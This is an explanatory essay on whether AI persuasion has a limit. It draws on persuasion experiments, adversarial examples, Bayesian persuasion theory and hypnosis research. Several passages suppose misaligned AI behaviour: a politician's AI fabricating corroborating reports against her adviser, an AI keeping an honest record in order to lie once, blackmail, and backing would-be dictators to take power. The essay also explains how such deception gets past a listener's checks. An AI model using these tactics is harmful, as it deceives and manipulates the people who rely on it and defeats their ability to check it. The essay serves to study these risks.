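# Whether there is a limit to how far an AI can influence a person

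## What a limit on machine influence would mean

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can change what people believe and do. In experiments, they have shifted political opinions, weakened belief in conspiracy theories and raised donations to charity. Researchers disagree about how far this influence could go as the systems improve, and about whether anything in human psychology would limit it.

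On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan said he was confident that no intelligence, however great, could construct "10 words that will make me kill myself", because words don't work that way. The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed, but raised an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the risks of AI, that machines could prevail over humans without persuading anyone of anything. Software can be copied onto more hardware, and Wiblin put the growth of the population of thinking machines at about 100% a year, against about 1% for humans. Machines no cleverer than a competent adult could therefore come to outnumber and outwork people. Caplan was not worried, so long as the machines serve human ends, but they may be dangerous even if he is right about the ten words.

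Other replies do concern persuasion, and they also concede the extreme case. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems that pursue aims their users do not share, does not claim that such a system could convince anyone that 1+1=3. The system would not need to do that to mislead someone. In the essay's example, a busy politician's AI, which has a record of good advice, falsely tells her that a long-standing human adviser is undermining her. Over the next month, a think-tank report, many emails from constituents and a remark by her chief of staff support the accusation, and much of this traces back to the same AI. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows her the weakest of it.

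In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on that forecasting scenario, imagines a highly persuasive AI as a few steps beyond Steve Jobs on a scale that runs up from a popular schoolmate through a very good salesman, rather than as a hypnotist whom everyone instantly obeys. He uses the bell curve to argue that the best humans don't mark the limit of what is possible. If a law of nature capped running speed at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would bunch together at that speed and nobody would stand out. Usain Bolt does stand out, which suggests that the top human speed depends on how many people have lived rather than on a natural ceiling. Alexander thinks the same is true of charisma. This is a good argument against a ceiling exactly at the level of the best human, but it doesn't estimate where the ceiling is. Charisma also differs from running in that listeners can grow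 wary of it.

Part of the disagreement is about terms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive machines would leave many people "one-shotted", which is gaming slang for defeated by a single blow. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes both. Strictly, superhuman persuasion means persuading people better than the best human persuaders do on the same task. A system could narrowly meet that standard and still fail to persuade most of the people it talks to, whereas Musk's phrase suggests a much stronger effect.

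### Persuasion, manipulation and hypnosis-like influence

A limit on how far an AI can influence a person through argument might not apply to deceit, so the kinds of influence need separate names.

Persuasion changes a person's beliefs or actions by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. For example, a colleague might say the train is quicker than the car and show the timetable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, contrasts this with manipulation, which avoids this inspection by deceiving people. Manipulation also includes exploiting a weakness in judgment. A booking site that announces "only two rooms left" when the hotel is half empty does both because the claim is false and the hurry it creates discourages checking.

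Hypnosis-like influence works without the person weighing reasons, through suggestion, absorption or an input that bypasses judgment. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described an everyday case, in which he scrolled through Twitter with one finger for two hours and then wondered what he had just done. He had stayed without reading any argument that he should.

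*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses a wider definition, counting as AI persuasion any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose task in 2022 was to check the language model LaMDA for discriminatory language, and who became convinced that it was sentient. Google did not want to convince him of that. The case is a good reason to leave intent out of the definitions and ask instead how a belief changed and whether the person could have stopped to examine it.

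The boundaries are unclear in practice. An adviser can mislead by choosing which true things to say. A person who can inspect a reason may not do so, or may do it badly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that participants were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, an essay on safeguards, makes a different distinction, between two ends of a spectrum. At one end is recognisable persuasion, in which the system is charming, builds trust, reports selectively and later uses that trust. This end includes both honest argument and manipulation, and an outsider who read the whole record could follow how it worked. At the other end are adversarial inputs, which would resemble optical illusions but affect thinking in general, quickly and perhaps without conscious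 processing. The essay accepts Caplan's claim for ten common English words, but expresses less confidence in it for ten strings of ten arbitrary characters, and much less for five seconds of unrestricted sound. Ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000 carry about 143 bits of information, while five seconds of telephone-quality audio carry 320,000. The audio therefore gives far more room to search for a harmful input, though this is not evidence that one exists.

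### Four limits

A limit on AI influence could apply to a single message, a conversation, one person over months, or a population. Caplan claims that no single message, received without prior contact, will move him that far. A limit on one conversation is a stronger claim, because the system can answer objections and find out what the person cares about. A limit over months also has to hold as the person comes to trust the system and gets into the habit of using it. A limit on a population concerns how many people the system moves in total, which depends on how many it reaches.

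In the example of the politician and her adviser, no single message from the AI would turn her against him, and if it pressed its case for an hour, she would probably call him and ask. So there is a limit to what one message or one conversation can do, but a month of apparent corroboration, on top of the AI's record of good advice, would turn her against him.

A conversation can also have a large effect that mostly fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, an average shift of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale had shrunk to 1.9. We can't infer from this result, which followed a brief encounter, what months of regular conversation would do. The researchers list repeated conversations among the questions for future work.

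A system's effect on a population depends on how many people it talks to as well as how often it persuades them. A system that changes the vote of only one in every hundred people it talks to would still change 100,000 votes if it talked to an electorate of ten million. Burtell and Woodside worry about this kind of reach, since a machine that addresses millions of people directly does not have to wait for them to persuade one another. But a system that persuades almost everyone it talks to would barely move public opinion if only a few hundred people agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions, a typed conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

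### Adversarial examples and training on approval

No one knows how to write an input that bypasses a person's judgment. If strong ones exist, someone would have to find them by searching, and machine learning provides methods for that.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier sorts things into categories, for example by labelling a photograph "bear". To make an image classifier answer "truck" instead, a researcher computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the score for "truck", changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The perturbation size, or epsilon, is the most that any pixel may change on a scale of 0 to 255. When epsilon is small, a person still sees a bear in the altered photograph, but the classifier labels it "truck".

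The procedure requires knowing how the classifier's score responds to each pixel, and nobody can measure the equivalent in a human brain. Researchers therefore optimise the picture against image-recognition programs, which act as surrogate models for the brain, and then show it to people. An input transfers if it is optimised against one system and also affects another. Sohl-Dickstein reported that such pictures do transfer to people. His team showed participants two images, neither of a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. At an epsilon of two, the alteration biased their choices by 2 to 3% towards the image that the programs took for a cat.

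That is a slight bias in a forced choice about pictures, which is far from a change in belief or action. It is still relevant to whether influence has a limit, because something the participants could barely see changed their answers without giving them any reason they could evaluate. Experiments can therefore test whether some inputs bypass judgment, but how strong such inputs can get is still an open question.

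Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a search for answers that people approve of. Developers ask people to rate or compare a language model's answers, then use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate new answers. Over many rounds, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Nobody has to specify what makes an answer likeable, because the adjustments reinforce whatever raises the score.

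Accuracy often raises an answer's score from the reward model. Burtell and Woodside cite a rise for GPT-4 from about 29% to 59% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful question answering, after RLHF. Agreeing with the user may also raise the score, which leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. RLHF can therefore teach a model something about human weaknesses without anyone intending it. But a high score doesn't establish influence, because a reader can like an answer without being persuaded by it. The reward model is also only a stand-in for human raters, so a very high score may result from an error that no person would share.

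### How experiments measure persuasion

Much of the evidence about conversation comes from one design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, are randomly assigned to talk with a persuader or have a control conversation about something unrelated, and then rate the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten British policy positions, averaged three 0-to-100 questions for each score, and had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a version for people who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Some talked to a chatbot that challenged their theory, some read a fact sheet, and the control group discussed with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

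Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. The control conversation accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, since people rarely answer a question exactly the same way twice, and a pleasant chat may leave them more agreeable. If the persuaded group's average rises from 50 to 57 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the effect is 57 minus 52, or 5 percentage points (pp).

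An average shift of 5 percentage points can come from very different individual changes, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed their minds. In a group of a hundred, everyone might have moved by 5 points, ten people might have moved by 50 while the rest stayed where they were, or thirty might have gone up by 20 while ten went down by 10. A person who moves from 15 to 20 is still firmly opposed, but one who moves from 48 to 53 crosses the midpoint. The effect of a uniform 5-point shift on a majority therefore depends on how many people start less than 5 points below the midpoint. If eight in a hundred do, the shift produces eight new supporters.

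Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems had an average effect of about 14 percentage points in the first two studies. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Some of those people might have changed their position without any persuasion, but this conversion rate gives a much more vivid idea of the effect than the average does.

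The ends of the scale can look like limits on influence, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 pp among those whose initial agreement was fairly high (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly reflect a lack of room to move. The scale also records only what people say. Burtell and Woodside use the psychologist Carl Hovland's distinction between an opinion, the answer someone usually gives to a particular question, and an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid something. They consider changes of attitude more dangerous because attitudes are closer to action. A rating given minutes after a chat is closer to an opinion in this sense, although experimenters usually call it an attitude.

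Such results can show that a certain amount of influence is possible, but they can't by themselves show that more is impossible. An effect of 14 percentage points means that those systems can have at least that much influence in that setting. Even where a study finds no effect, a better system or a longer conversation might still succeed. To establish a limit, researchers would need either a theoretical argument for one or a series of increasingly capable persuaders whose effects stop growing.

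## What theory says about a limit

Economic theory supplies one strict limit on persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a speaker can change a listener's decision by choosing what evidence she sees, when she reasons perfectly and knows he is choosing it for his own benefit. The limit depends on what she already believes and how sure she must be before she acts. It doesn't depend on the speaker's intelligence, so it would hold for any AI, however intelligent. Real listeners reason less well than the listener in the model, which loosens the limit and sometimes removes it.

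### A listener who reasons correctly

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not, while the judge wants to reach the right verdict. She initially thinks there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report whatever he finds. She acquits if he investigates nothing, and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if he uncovers the whole truth every time.

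He can double that figure with an investigation that always accuses the guilty and accuses the innocent with probability 3/7. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation accuses all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. The judge knows how it works, so she knows that half of the accused are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. (The model assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, but he could avoid the tie by accusing slightly fewer of the innocent.) She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, though she knows that only 30 of them are guilty.

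No investigation can raise the figure above 60%. The judge revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, so she can't expect the evidence to move her in a particular direction. If she expected to be more confident of guilt tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. The average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must therefore equal her earlier belief. In the example, she ends at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, and the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her starting belief.

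Suppose the listener's belief starts at p, she acts only if it reaches a higher threshold t, and the speaker has a chance x of getting her there. Her later belief is at least t when he succeeds and at least zero when he fails, so on average it is at least x times t. Since that average equals p, x can't be more than p/t. For the judge, p is 0.3 and t is 0.5, so the chance is at most 60%.

The same formula gives a much lower limit for unlikely claims. Suppose a company treasurer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that her bank will fail tomorrow, and she would move the firm's money only if she were 90% sure. An AI that wants her to move it can succeed with a probability of at most 0.001/0.9, or about 0.11%. That figure includes the cases where the bank really is about to fail. In a million such situations, the bank fails in 1,000. The AI's best policy is to raise the alarm in all of those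 and in 111 of the other 999,000, because 1,000 true alarms out of 1,111 are just enough to make her 90% sure. If the bank is sound, the AI therefore has about one chance in 9,000 of convincing her that it isn't.

Lying doesn't help the speaker. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he gains no more under any other rules of communication, including rules that let him hide evidence or say whatever he likes, because a listener who understands his motives discounts what he says. Talking for longer doesn't help either. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica 2019) explains that a plan to investigate further after seeing the first results amounts to a more elaborate first investigation. The bound therefore applies to a single message, an hour's conversation or a year of conversations, as long as p is what she believed at the start. The number of arguments the speaker has doesn't matter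 either, since p is her belief that the action is right, all things considered.

This persuasion doesn't make the judge less accurate. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 30 people correctly and acquits 40 correctly, so she is again right in 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms listeners, those listeners may not be fully rational. In their model of lobbying, a lobbyist facing a rational politician funds either a fully revealing study or none, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. One explanation they offer is that the intended audience isn't fully rational.

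The bound also assumes that speaker and listener start from the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who can run a public trial of a policy in the hope that a bureaucrat will work harder on it. No trial helps her on average if the two share a starting belief, but if she is more optimistic than he is, she can expect the results to raise his belief, although he doesn't expect that himself. An AI that knows something the listener doesn't is in the politician's position. If the treasurer's bank is failing, the AI can show her the accounts, and her low starting belief that it is failing won't stop her from moving her money out.

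Finally, the model lets the speaker change only what the listener believes. He may not pay her, threaten her or otherwise change what she stands to gain. Kamenica's review lists incentives and making an action easier as ways to influence behaviour that are separate from changing beliefs. An AI that blackmails someone, or that does so much of her work that she can't manage without it, is using incentives, so p/t doesn't limit its influence.

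### How real listeners loosen the bound

The judge in the model knows exactly how the prosecutor selects his evidence. Suppose instead that she thinks his investigations accuse only 5% of innocent people, when they accuse everyone. Each accusation then raises her belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to about 90%, and she convicts all 100 defendants. The bound no longer holds, because her beliefs after the investigations don't average out to her earlier belief.

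This mistake is easy to make when the AI has a good record. If the treasurer's AI has served her well for years, she may reasonably think that it would wrongly announce a bank failure no more than once in 10,000 days. On that assumption, a single announcement raises her probability of a bank failure from 0.1% to 91%, and she moves the money. An AI that was honest for years in order to lie once would succeed on the day it lied. She could protect herself only by allowing in advance for the possibility that the AI had built its record to deceive her.

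Listeners can also misjudge an explanation. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a speaker who wants to convince someone that two things don't affect each other when one does affect the other. A sophisticated listener resists, because the speaker can never prove that some third factor explains the whole connection. A naive listener may be persuaded if any part of her own explanation is wrong, because the speaker can correctly refute that part and offer a different explanation that fits the facts. The paper calls one version of this "persuasion by nitpicking", since the error may have little to do with whether one thing affects the other.

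People also forget where they heard things, or never find out, and then count the same evidence several times. The politician whose AI turned her against her adviser had this problem, since the think-tank report and many of the emails came from the same AI that accused him. Suppose she begins with one chance in a thousand that he is disloyal, and that each report is ten times as likely to reach her if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. The first report raises her estimate to about 1%. If three more reports merely repeat the first, her estimate should stay there. If she treats them as independent, it rises to about 9%, then 50%, then 91%.

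Economists call this correlation neglect, and it can remove the limit. Levy and colleagues showed in 2022 that a speaker who sends enough messages, correlated in the right way, can bring such a listener to essentially any belief the speaker likes, whatever the truth is. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) contrasts this with under-reaction, which leaves a limit in place. A listener who under-reacts moves only part of the way towards the belief that the evidence warrants.

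Suppose a listener starts at 50% on some claim and moves her belief only half of the way to where the evidence points. The speaker shows her conclusive evidence of whether the claim is true. If it is false, she falls to 25% and he stops. If it is true, she rises to 75%, and he keeps showing her conclusive evidence, which takes her to 87.5% and eventually close to 100%. Her final belief therefore averages close to 62.5%. Everything he showed her was true, but he raised the average above 50% by choosing when to stop. Azrieli and Das prove that no sequence of messages could raise her average above 75%.

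In their version of the courtroom, this judge starts out 25% sure that a defendant is guilty and convicts at 50%. Because she under-reacts to evidence, she convicts at most a third of defendants after a single investigation, compared with half if she reasoned correctly. Over many messages the maximum rises to 62.5%, though it is not known how close a speaker can get to it. A stubborn listener may therefore be harder to influence than a rational one in a single exchange, but easier to influence over several months.

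The bound also holds only if the threshold is fixed, and people's thresholds vary with how a question is worded. The treasurer who insists on being 90% sure before she moves the firm's money might need to be only 1% sure before taking "a sensible precaution overnight". If both phrases describe the same transfer, with the same risks, her preferences are inconsistent. At a threshold of 1%, p/t rises to 10%, about ninety times what it was, without the AI having to change her beliefs about the bank.

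Some preferences allow a speaker to succeed every time. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) uses the term full persuasion for the case where the listener does what the speaker wants, whatever the truth turns out to be. This can't happen with the judge, because a judge who would convict after every possible result would also convict without an investigation. It can happen with a driver who hates not knowing how long a journey will take. The motorway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 30 when it is jammed, while the back road always takes 32. She takes the back road when she is unsure about the traffic, but once she knows, she takes the motorway even if it is jammed. A speaker who wants her on the motorway can therefore always succeed by telling her the truth about the traffic.

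Another problem with the bound is that people don't hold probabilities for things they have never thought of. *bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion in which an economist relates the model to persuasive AI, includes the objection that in most cases it would be practically impossible to list all the states the world could be in. If a speaker introduces an idea that is new to the listener, she had no p beforehand, so p/t can't be calculated. The bound also applies only to messages that she weighs as evidence. If, as some researchers argue, every imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, people may be influenced by inputs that the bound doesn't cover.

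### Leaders, weaknesses and rehearsal

People who expect AI to be extremely persuasive seldom argue from this model and more often point to historical leaders. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, recounts its author's debate with a friend who thought that societies resist anyone who tries to gain power over them. The author answered that if Hitler, Lenin or Napoleon could take over a nation, a superintelligence could too, by finding suitable people and helping them do it. The argument doesn't depend on how these leaders succeeded, only on the fact that they did so with human abilities.

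A common reply is that leaders owe their power to circumstances more than skill. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once, in one country, and there is little sign that they could have done it elsewhere. Lenin failed for years until a war created his opportunity. Many others with the same ambitions never succeeded, so looking only at those who did exaggerates what skill can do. The essay answers that an AI can also wait for an opportunity, help to destabilise a stable society, and back many candidates at once, dropping those who make no progress. It adds that pure luck would not easily explain why dictators tend to have an unusually explicit desire for power, or why Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out.

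This is fair evidence that skill raises the odds, but it is little evidence of how far anyone can move a particular listener. A dictator needs only enough followers to coerce everyone else, and the people who come to his meetings are largely those who were ready to agree. An AI that backs many candidates and keeps the successful ones would also be finding persuadable people rather than persuading resistant ones.

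The argument from inconsistent preferences holds that how far an individual can be led depends on how much her wishes conflict, and that everyone's conflict to some degree. Someone may want both to save money and to spend it, and an adviser who sees the conflict can bring up whichever wish suits him. In the extreme case, a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge her a small fee for each swap until she held what she started with and had less money. She would have agreed to every swap, and he would have told her nothing false.

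But the same inconsistency makes the result unstable. If wording changed her mind, a friend who words the choice differently can change it back, and so can a night's sleep. She may also notice after the second fee that she is going in circles. The weakness therefore matters most when a decision is quick and hard to undo, such as a bank transfer or a signature, and less when the speaker needs her to keep doing something for months.

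Detailed knowledge of the listener would help a speaker find such weaknesses. Many people have left years of writing online, and an AI could read all of it. Against a listener who reasons correctly, though, this knowledge helps only modestly. Suppose the prosecutor can't tell whether a judge must be 50% or 60% sure of guilt to convict, and thinks the two equally likely. His best plan is to aim for the 60% threshold, which gets him a conviction in half of all cases. If he knew each judge's threshold, he would get convictions in 60% of cases before judges with the lower threshold and 50% before the others, or 55% on average. Knowing a judge's threshold helps him reach the bound but doesn't raise it. Against a listener who makes mistakes, such knowledge could help much more, because the speaker would know which mistakes she makes. People may also not differ enough for this to matter much. If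 a hundred or so profiles captured most of what moves people, advertisers and political campaigns would already have a large part of the benefit.

One commenter on the essay suggests that if an AI can simulate a person accurately, it can try many arguments on the simulation and use whichever works best. Researchers already build crude simulations of listeners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to play a listener with correlation neglect and gives it the formula for the error it should make.

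Another commenter doubted that choosing arguments is more than a small part of persuasion. The cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games, and the same words have a different effect when they come from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Trying more arguments on an imperfect simulation also makes it more likely that the winning argument exploits an error in the simulation rather than a weakness in the person. Rehearsal is therefore only as good as the simulation, and checking the simulation's accuracy requires contact with real people.

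### Resistance

An AI can't take back what it says to a real person, whereas a chess program can try a move, look at the reply and return to the earlier position as often as it likes. If the AI says the wrong thing, the listener becomes suspicious and remembers it, perhaps into the next year. Conversation is also noisy, so the AI often can't tell which remark had the effect. Both facts suggest that extra intelligence will bring smaller gains in persuasion than in chess. The best counterargument is that a system with millions of users can try different remarks on similar people and keep what works. But this only shows what works on average for people of a certain type, and a particular listener may be an exception.

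She can also end the conversation, or ask someone else. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the judge who convicts is exactly undecided between the two verdicts, so even a little extra evidence of her own would improve her decisions. If the prosecutor expects her to check, he may have to leave her more certain of guilt. To leave her 75% sure instead of 50%, he would have to accept convictions in 40% of cases instead of 60%. But an AI may control what she finds when she checks, as the politician's AI did. In role-played games where one person plays a confined AI and another plays its guard, some guards have let the AI out, but both players know that the outcome has no real consequences.

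The friend in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued more broadly that the world reacts to attempts at influence. An attacker can suddenly take control of a computer, and the same attack will work on an identical one. But people notice that something odd is happening, warn each other and push back. He said there is something close to an efficient market for power, in which an easy way to gain influence doesn't stay available for long.

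In the model, adapting means learning how the speaker selects his evidence. If the judge who believed that only 5% of innocent people face accusation later discovers who was guilty, she will find that 70 of the 100 people she convicted were innocent. She will then treat an accusation as worthless and go back to acquitting. The bound holds again, but only after 70 wrongful convictions, and only because she saw how the cases turned out. The treasurer would get such feedback within a day, when she learned whether her bank had failed, but the politician might never find out whether her adviser was loyal.

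The essay again answers the friend with history. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have held power for life, so the market for power isn't efficient enough to stop everybody. Critics can respond that even dictators worked within limits that others set. The essay concedes some limits but notes that Stalin still got the atomic bomb. Its readers disagreed about what happens when many people have persuasive machines. One expected more competitors and a flatter distribution of power, while another thought that a small group owning the most expensive machines might take nearly all the power.

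### One listener or many

Only some of these arguments limit what an AI can do in a single conversation. The strictest limit is p/t, which holds for one person over any length of time, but only if she understands how the speaker selects what he tells her and doesn't count any evidence twice. Within a conversation, the speaker also can't rewind the listener, the exchange is noisy, and she is free to check what he says or leave. These constraints apply to ordinary people as well. They make strong influence harder but don't rule it out, and nobody has quantified them.

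Adaptation, competition and the need for the right historical moment limit only what an AI can do to a population. The first person to meet a new form of deception gets no help from what others will learn from her case. A trick that works for only a week before the news spreads is of limited use in a campaign, but it still harms the people it deceives during that week. The argument from charismatic leaders also concerns populations, since it shows that one mind can come to direct millions of people, most of whom it never spoke to.

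The strict bound can also be much less reassuring when an AI talks to many people. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that the bound can be applied to each listener separately if the speaker messages each one privately and each cares only about her own decision. An AI with one chance in 9,000 of convincing any one person that a sound bank is about to fail would convince about 11,000 people out of 100 million. Those people could protect themselves by asking others whether they had been warned too. The AI's policy would be to alarm everybody if the bank really were failing, so finding a single customer who had heard nothing would prove the alarm false.

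The results don't extend easily to private messages among people who care about what the others will do. In a bank run, for example, a customer who thinks a rumour about the bank is false may still withdraw her money if she expects enough other people to believe it, and her withdrawal gives the next customer a better reason to withdraw.

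## What hypnosis research shows about suggestion

The p/t bound applies only to messages that a listener weighs as evidence, and a hypnotist doesn't offer evidence. He tells a volunteer that her hand is growing heavy, and the hand sinks, although she knows it is empty. Psychologists have studied such responses with standard tests for more than sixty years. Their results give some idea of how strongly suggestion affects people and whether a human has to deliver it.

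### Inside a session

A session usually starts with an induction, in which the hypnotist asks the person to relax, fix her gaze and concentrate on his voice. He then makes suggestions, which describe things as happening to her ("your arm is rising") instead of asking her to do them ("raise your arm"). If the suggestion works, her arm rises and she feels that she didn't raise it.

In *Hypnotic safety suggestions reduce cortisol awakening response and morning heart rate*, trained medical students ran hypnosis sessions of about 30 minutes. They first suggested that the participant had a heavy weight in her right hand and watched whether the hand sank. They then asked her to imagine a place where she felt safe. Once she felt it fully, she was to open her eyes and write the letter S on a piece of paper. They told her that the feeling would return whenever she looked at the paper, folded it and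 put it in her pocket. This is called a posthypnotic suggestion because it is meant to work after the session ends.

Researchers disagree about why people respond to hypnotic suggestion. One view is that hypnosis is an altered state of consciousness, as *Awake or Sleeping?*, a review of sleep-related states, describes it. In support, *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* cites imaging studies in which an induction changed activity in the frontal areas of the brain and the thalamus before the hypnotist suggested anything specific. One theory of this kind attributes hypnosis to a breakdown in communication between the systems that carry out actions and those that monitor them. If that is right, a hypnotised person has partly lost a normal check on what she does.

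The rival view is that hypnosis involves no special state. The person responds because she expects to, wants to play her part well and becomes absorbed in what she is imagining. Changes in brain activity don't refute this, because relaxing and imagining change brain activity too. Cold control theory doesn't require a special state either. According to *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*, the theory holds that someone who hears a mosquito because it was suggested to her is deliberately imagining it but is unaware that she intends to, so the buzzing seems to come from outside.

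*Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?* (Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues, 2025) tested how much feeling hypnotised depends on expectation. Each participant listened to four six-minute recordings. Two were conventional inductions and two were shams, one of which was white noise. A computer program described one recording of each kind as a highly effective hypnotic technique and the other as a control procedure that could not hypnotise anyone. After each recording, participants sat quietly for five minutes and rated how deeply hypnotised they had felt, from 0 to 10.

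*Gamma power and beta envelope correlation are potential neural predictors* reports that, in this design, describing a conventional induction as a control lowered its average rating by 2.46 points. When the program described both kinds as hypnosis, the shams scored only 0.81 points below the real inductions. The description mattered about three times as much as the content. The content still seems to have mattered a little, because participants had expected the shams to work just as well. However, these are ratings of a feeling, and people may have adjusted them to fit the program's descriptions.

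Kekecs and colleagues cite evidence that a hypnotic induction makes people only slightly more responsive to suggestion. They also describe an experiment in which suggestions of pain relief worked as well after a dummy pill, which the researchers called a hypnotic drug, as after a standard induction. If expectation produces most of the effect, an AI could hypnotise anyone who believes that it can, but it would have much less success with someone who didn't know they were supposed to be hypnotised.

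### How much people differ

The most common test is the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, which takes about an hour. After an induction, people hear 12 suggestions and later record which ones they followed. Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, list them:

- The head falls forward, the eyes close, a hand sinks, and the two hands move towards each other.
- The person can't lift an arm, separate her locked fingers, bend an arm, shake her head or open her eyes.
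- She experiences a fly that isn't there, later acts on a posthypnotic suggestion, and forgets what happened in the session.

Form C of the Stanford scale is harder. *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders* describes it as having two suggestions of movement, two in which the person tries and fails to move, and eight that alter perception, memory or thought. The hypnotist tests one person at a time and decides whether that person has passed each item, so the score depends less on self-report.

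Zech and colleagues combined Harvard scores from 1,963 people in 15 studies, leaving out the item on forgetting because most of the studies had recorded it inconsistently. They found that 12.2% of people followed three or fewer of the remaining 11 suggestions, 56.8% followed four to seven, and 31.0% followed eight or more. But most were students or volunteers, and people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually open to hypnosis.

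Other groups scored very differently on a short version of the test, with only the five suggestions of being unable to move. In four studies of surgical patients, volunteers and sports students, 37% of people followed none of the five. Among people at a hypnosis meeting, 10% followed none. In the larger, mostly student group, the figure for the same five items was 13%. The short test may produce lower scores, so the difference may not be entirely due to who took it. But the student figures probably exaggerate how responsive the general public is.

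A person's hypnotizability score changes little over the years. *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989) followed 50 people who took a Stanford test as students and again 25 years later. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Half of the people moved by no more than one point on the 12-point scale. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* cites a correlation of 0.69 between two tests taken on the same day in a Polish sample, so much of the apparent change over 25 years may be error in the test.

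*Is hypnotic suggestibility a stable trait?* (2008) argues against treating the score as fixed. In that study, scores fell at the second session, participants lost interest, and their expectations explained a sizeable part of their responses. The two findings are compatible, because everyone's score can fall while the most responsive people remain the most responsive. Expectation may also be stable, since someone who decides that hypnosis doesn't work on her may believe it for decades.

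These differences mean that no single number can describe the limit of suggestion. A suggestion that has no effect on one person may make another unable to open her eyes. A population average would therefore understate how much a hypnotist, or an AI, could influence the people who respond most.

### Pain relief

Pain experiments give the best measure of the size of these differences. *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief* (Thompson, Terhune and colleagues) combined 85 experiments in which healthy volunteers experienced heat, cold, pressure or electric shocks with and without hypnosis. On average, hypnosis reduced pain from 5.5 to 4.0 on a scale of 0 to 10. The reduction depended on how suggestible the volunteer was and on whether the hypnotist directly suggested pain relief, for example by telling the volunteer that a glove was protecting their hand.

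| Suggestibility | Reduction with a direct suggestion of pain relief | Reduction without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 42% | 25% |
| Medium | 29% | 12% |
| Low | 17% | 0.5% |

Volunteers reported less pain under hypnosis, perhaps merely to please the hypnotist, but they also endured it for longer, which is harder to do for that reason. Suggestion can also increase pain. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, the average pain rating was 46 after neutral suggestions, 40 after suggestions of less pain and 56 after suggestions of more pain. Ratings tended to change more in both directions among people with higher suggestibility scores.

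The effect is smaller among patients. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* (Yim and Derbyshire, 2026) combined 57 randomised trials that compared hypnosis with a placebo, a waiting list or the usual treatment. Hypnosis reduced pain by 0.33 standard deviations, or less than one point on a ten-point scale, which most patients would barely notice. In 14 trials that compared hypnosis with relaxation, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

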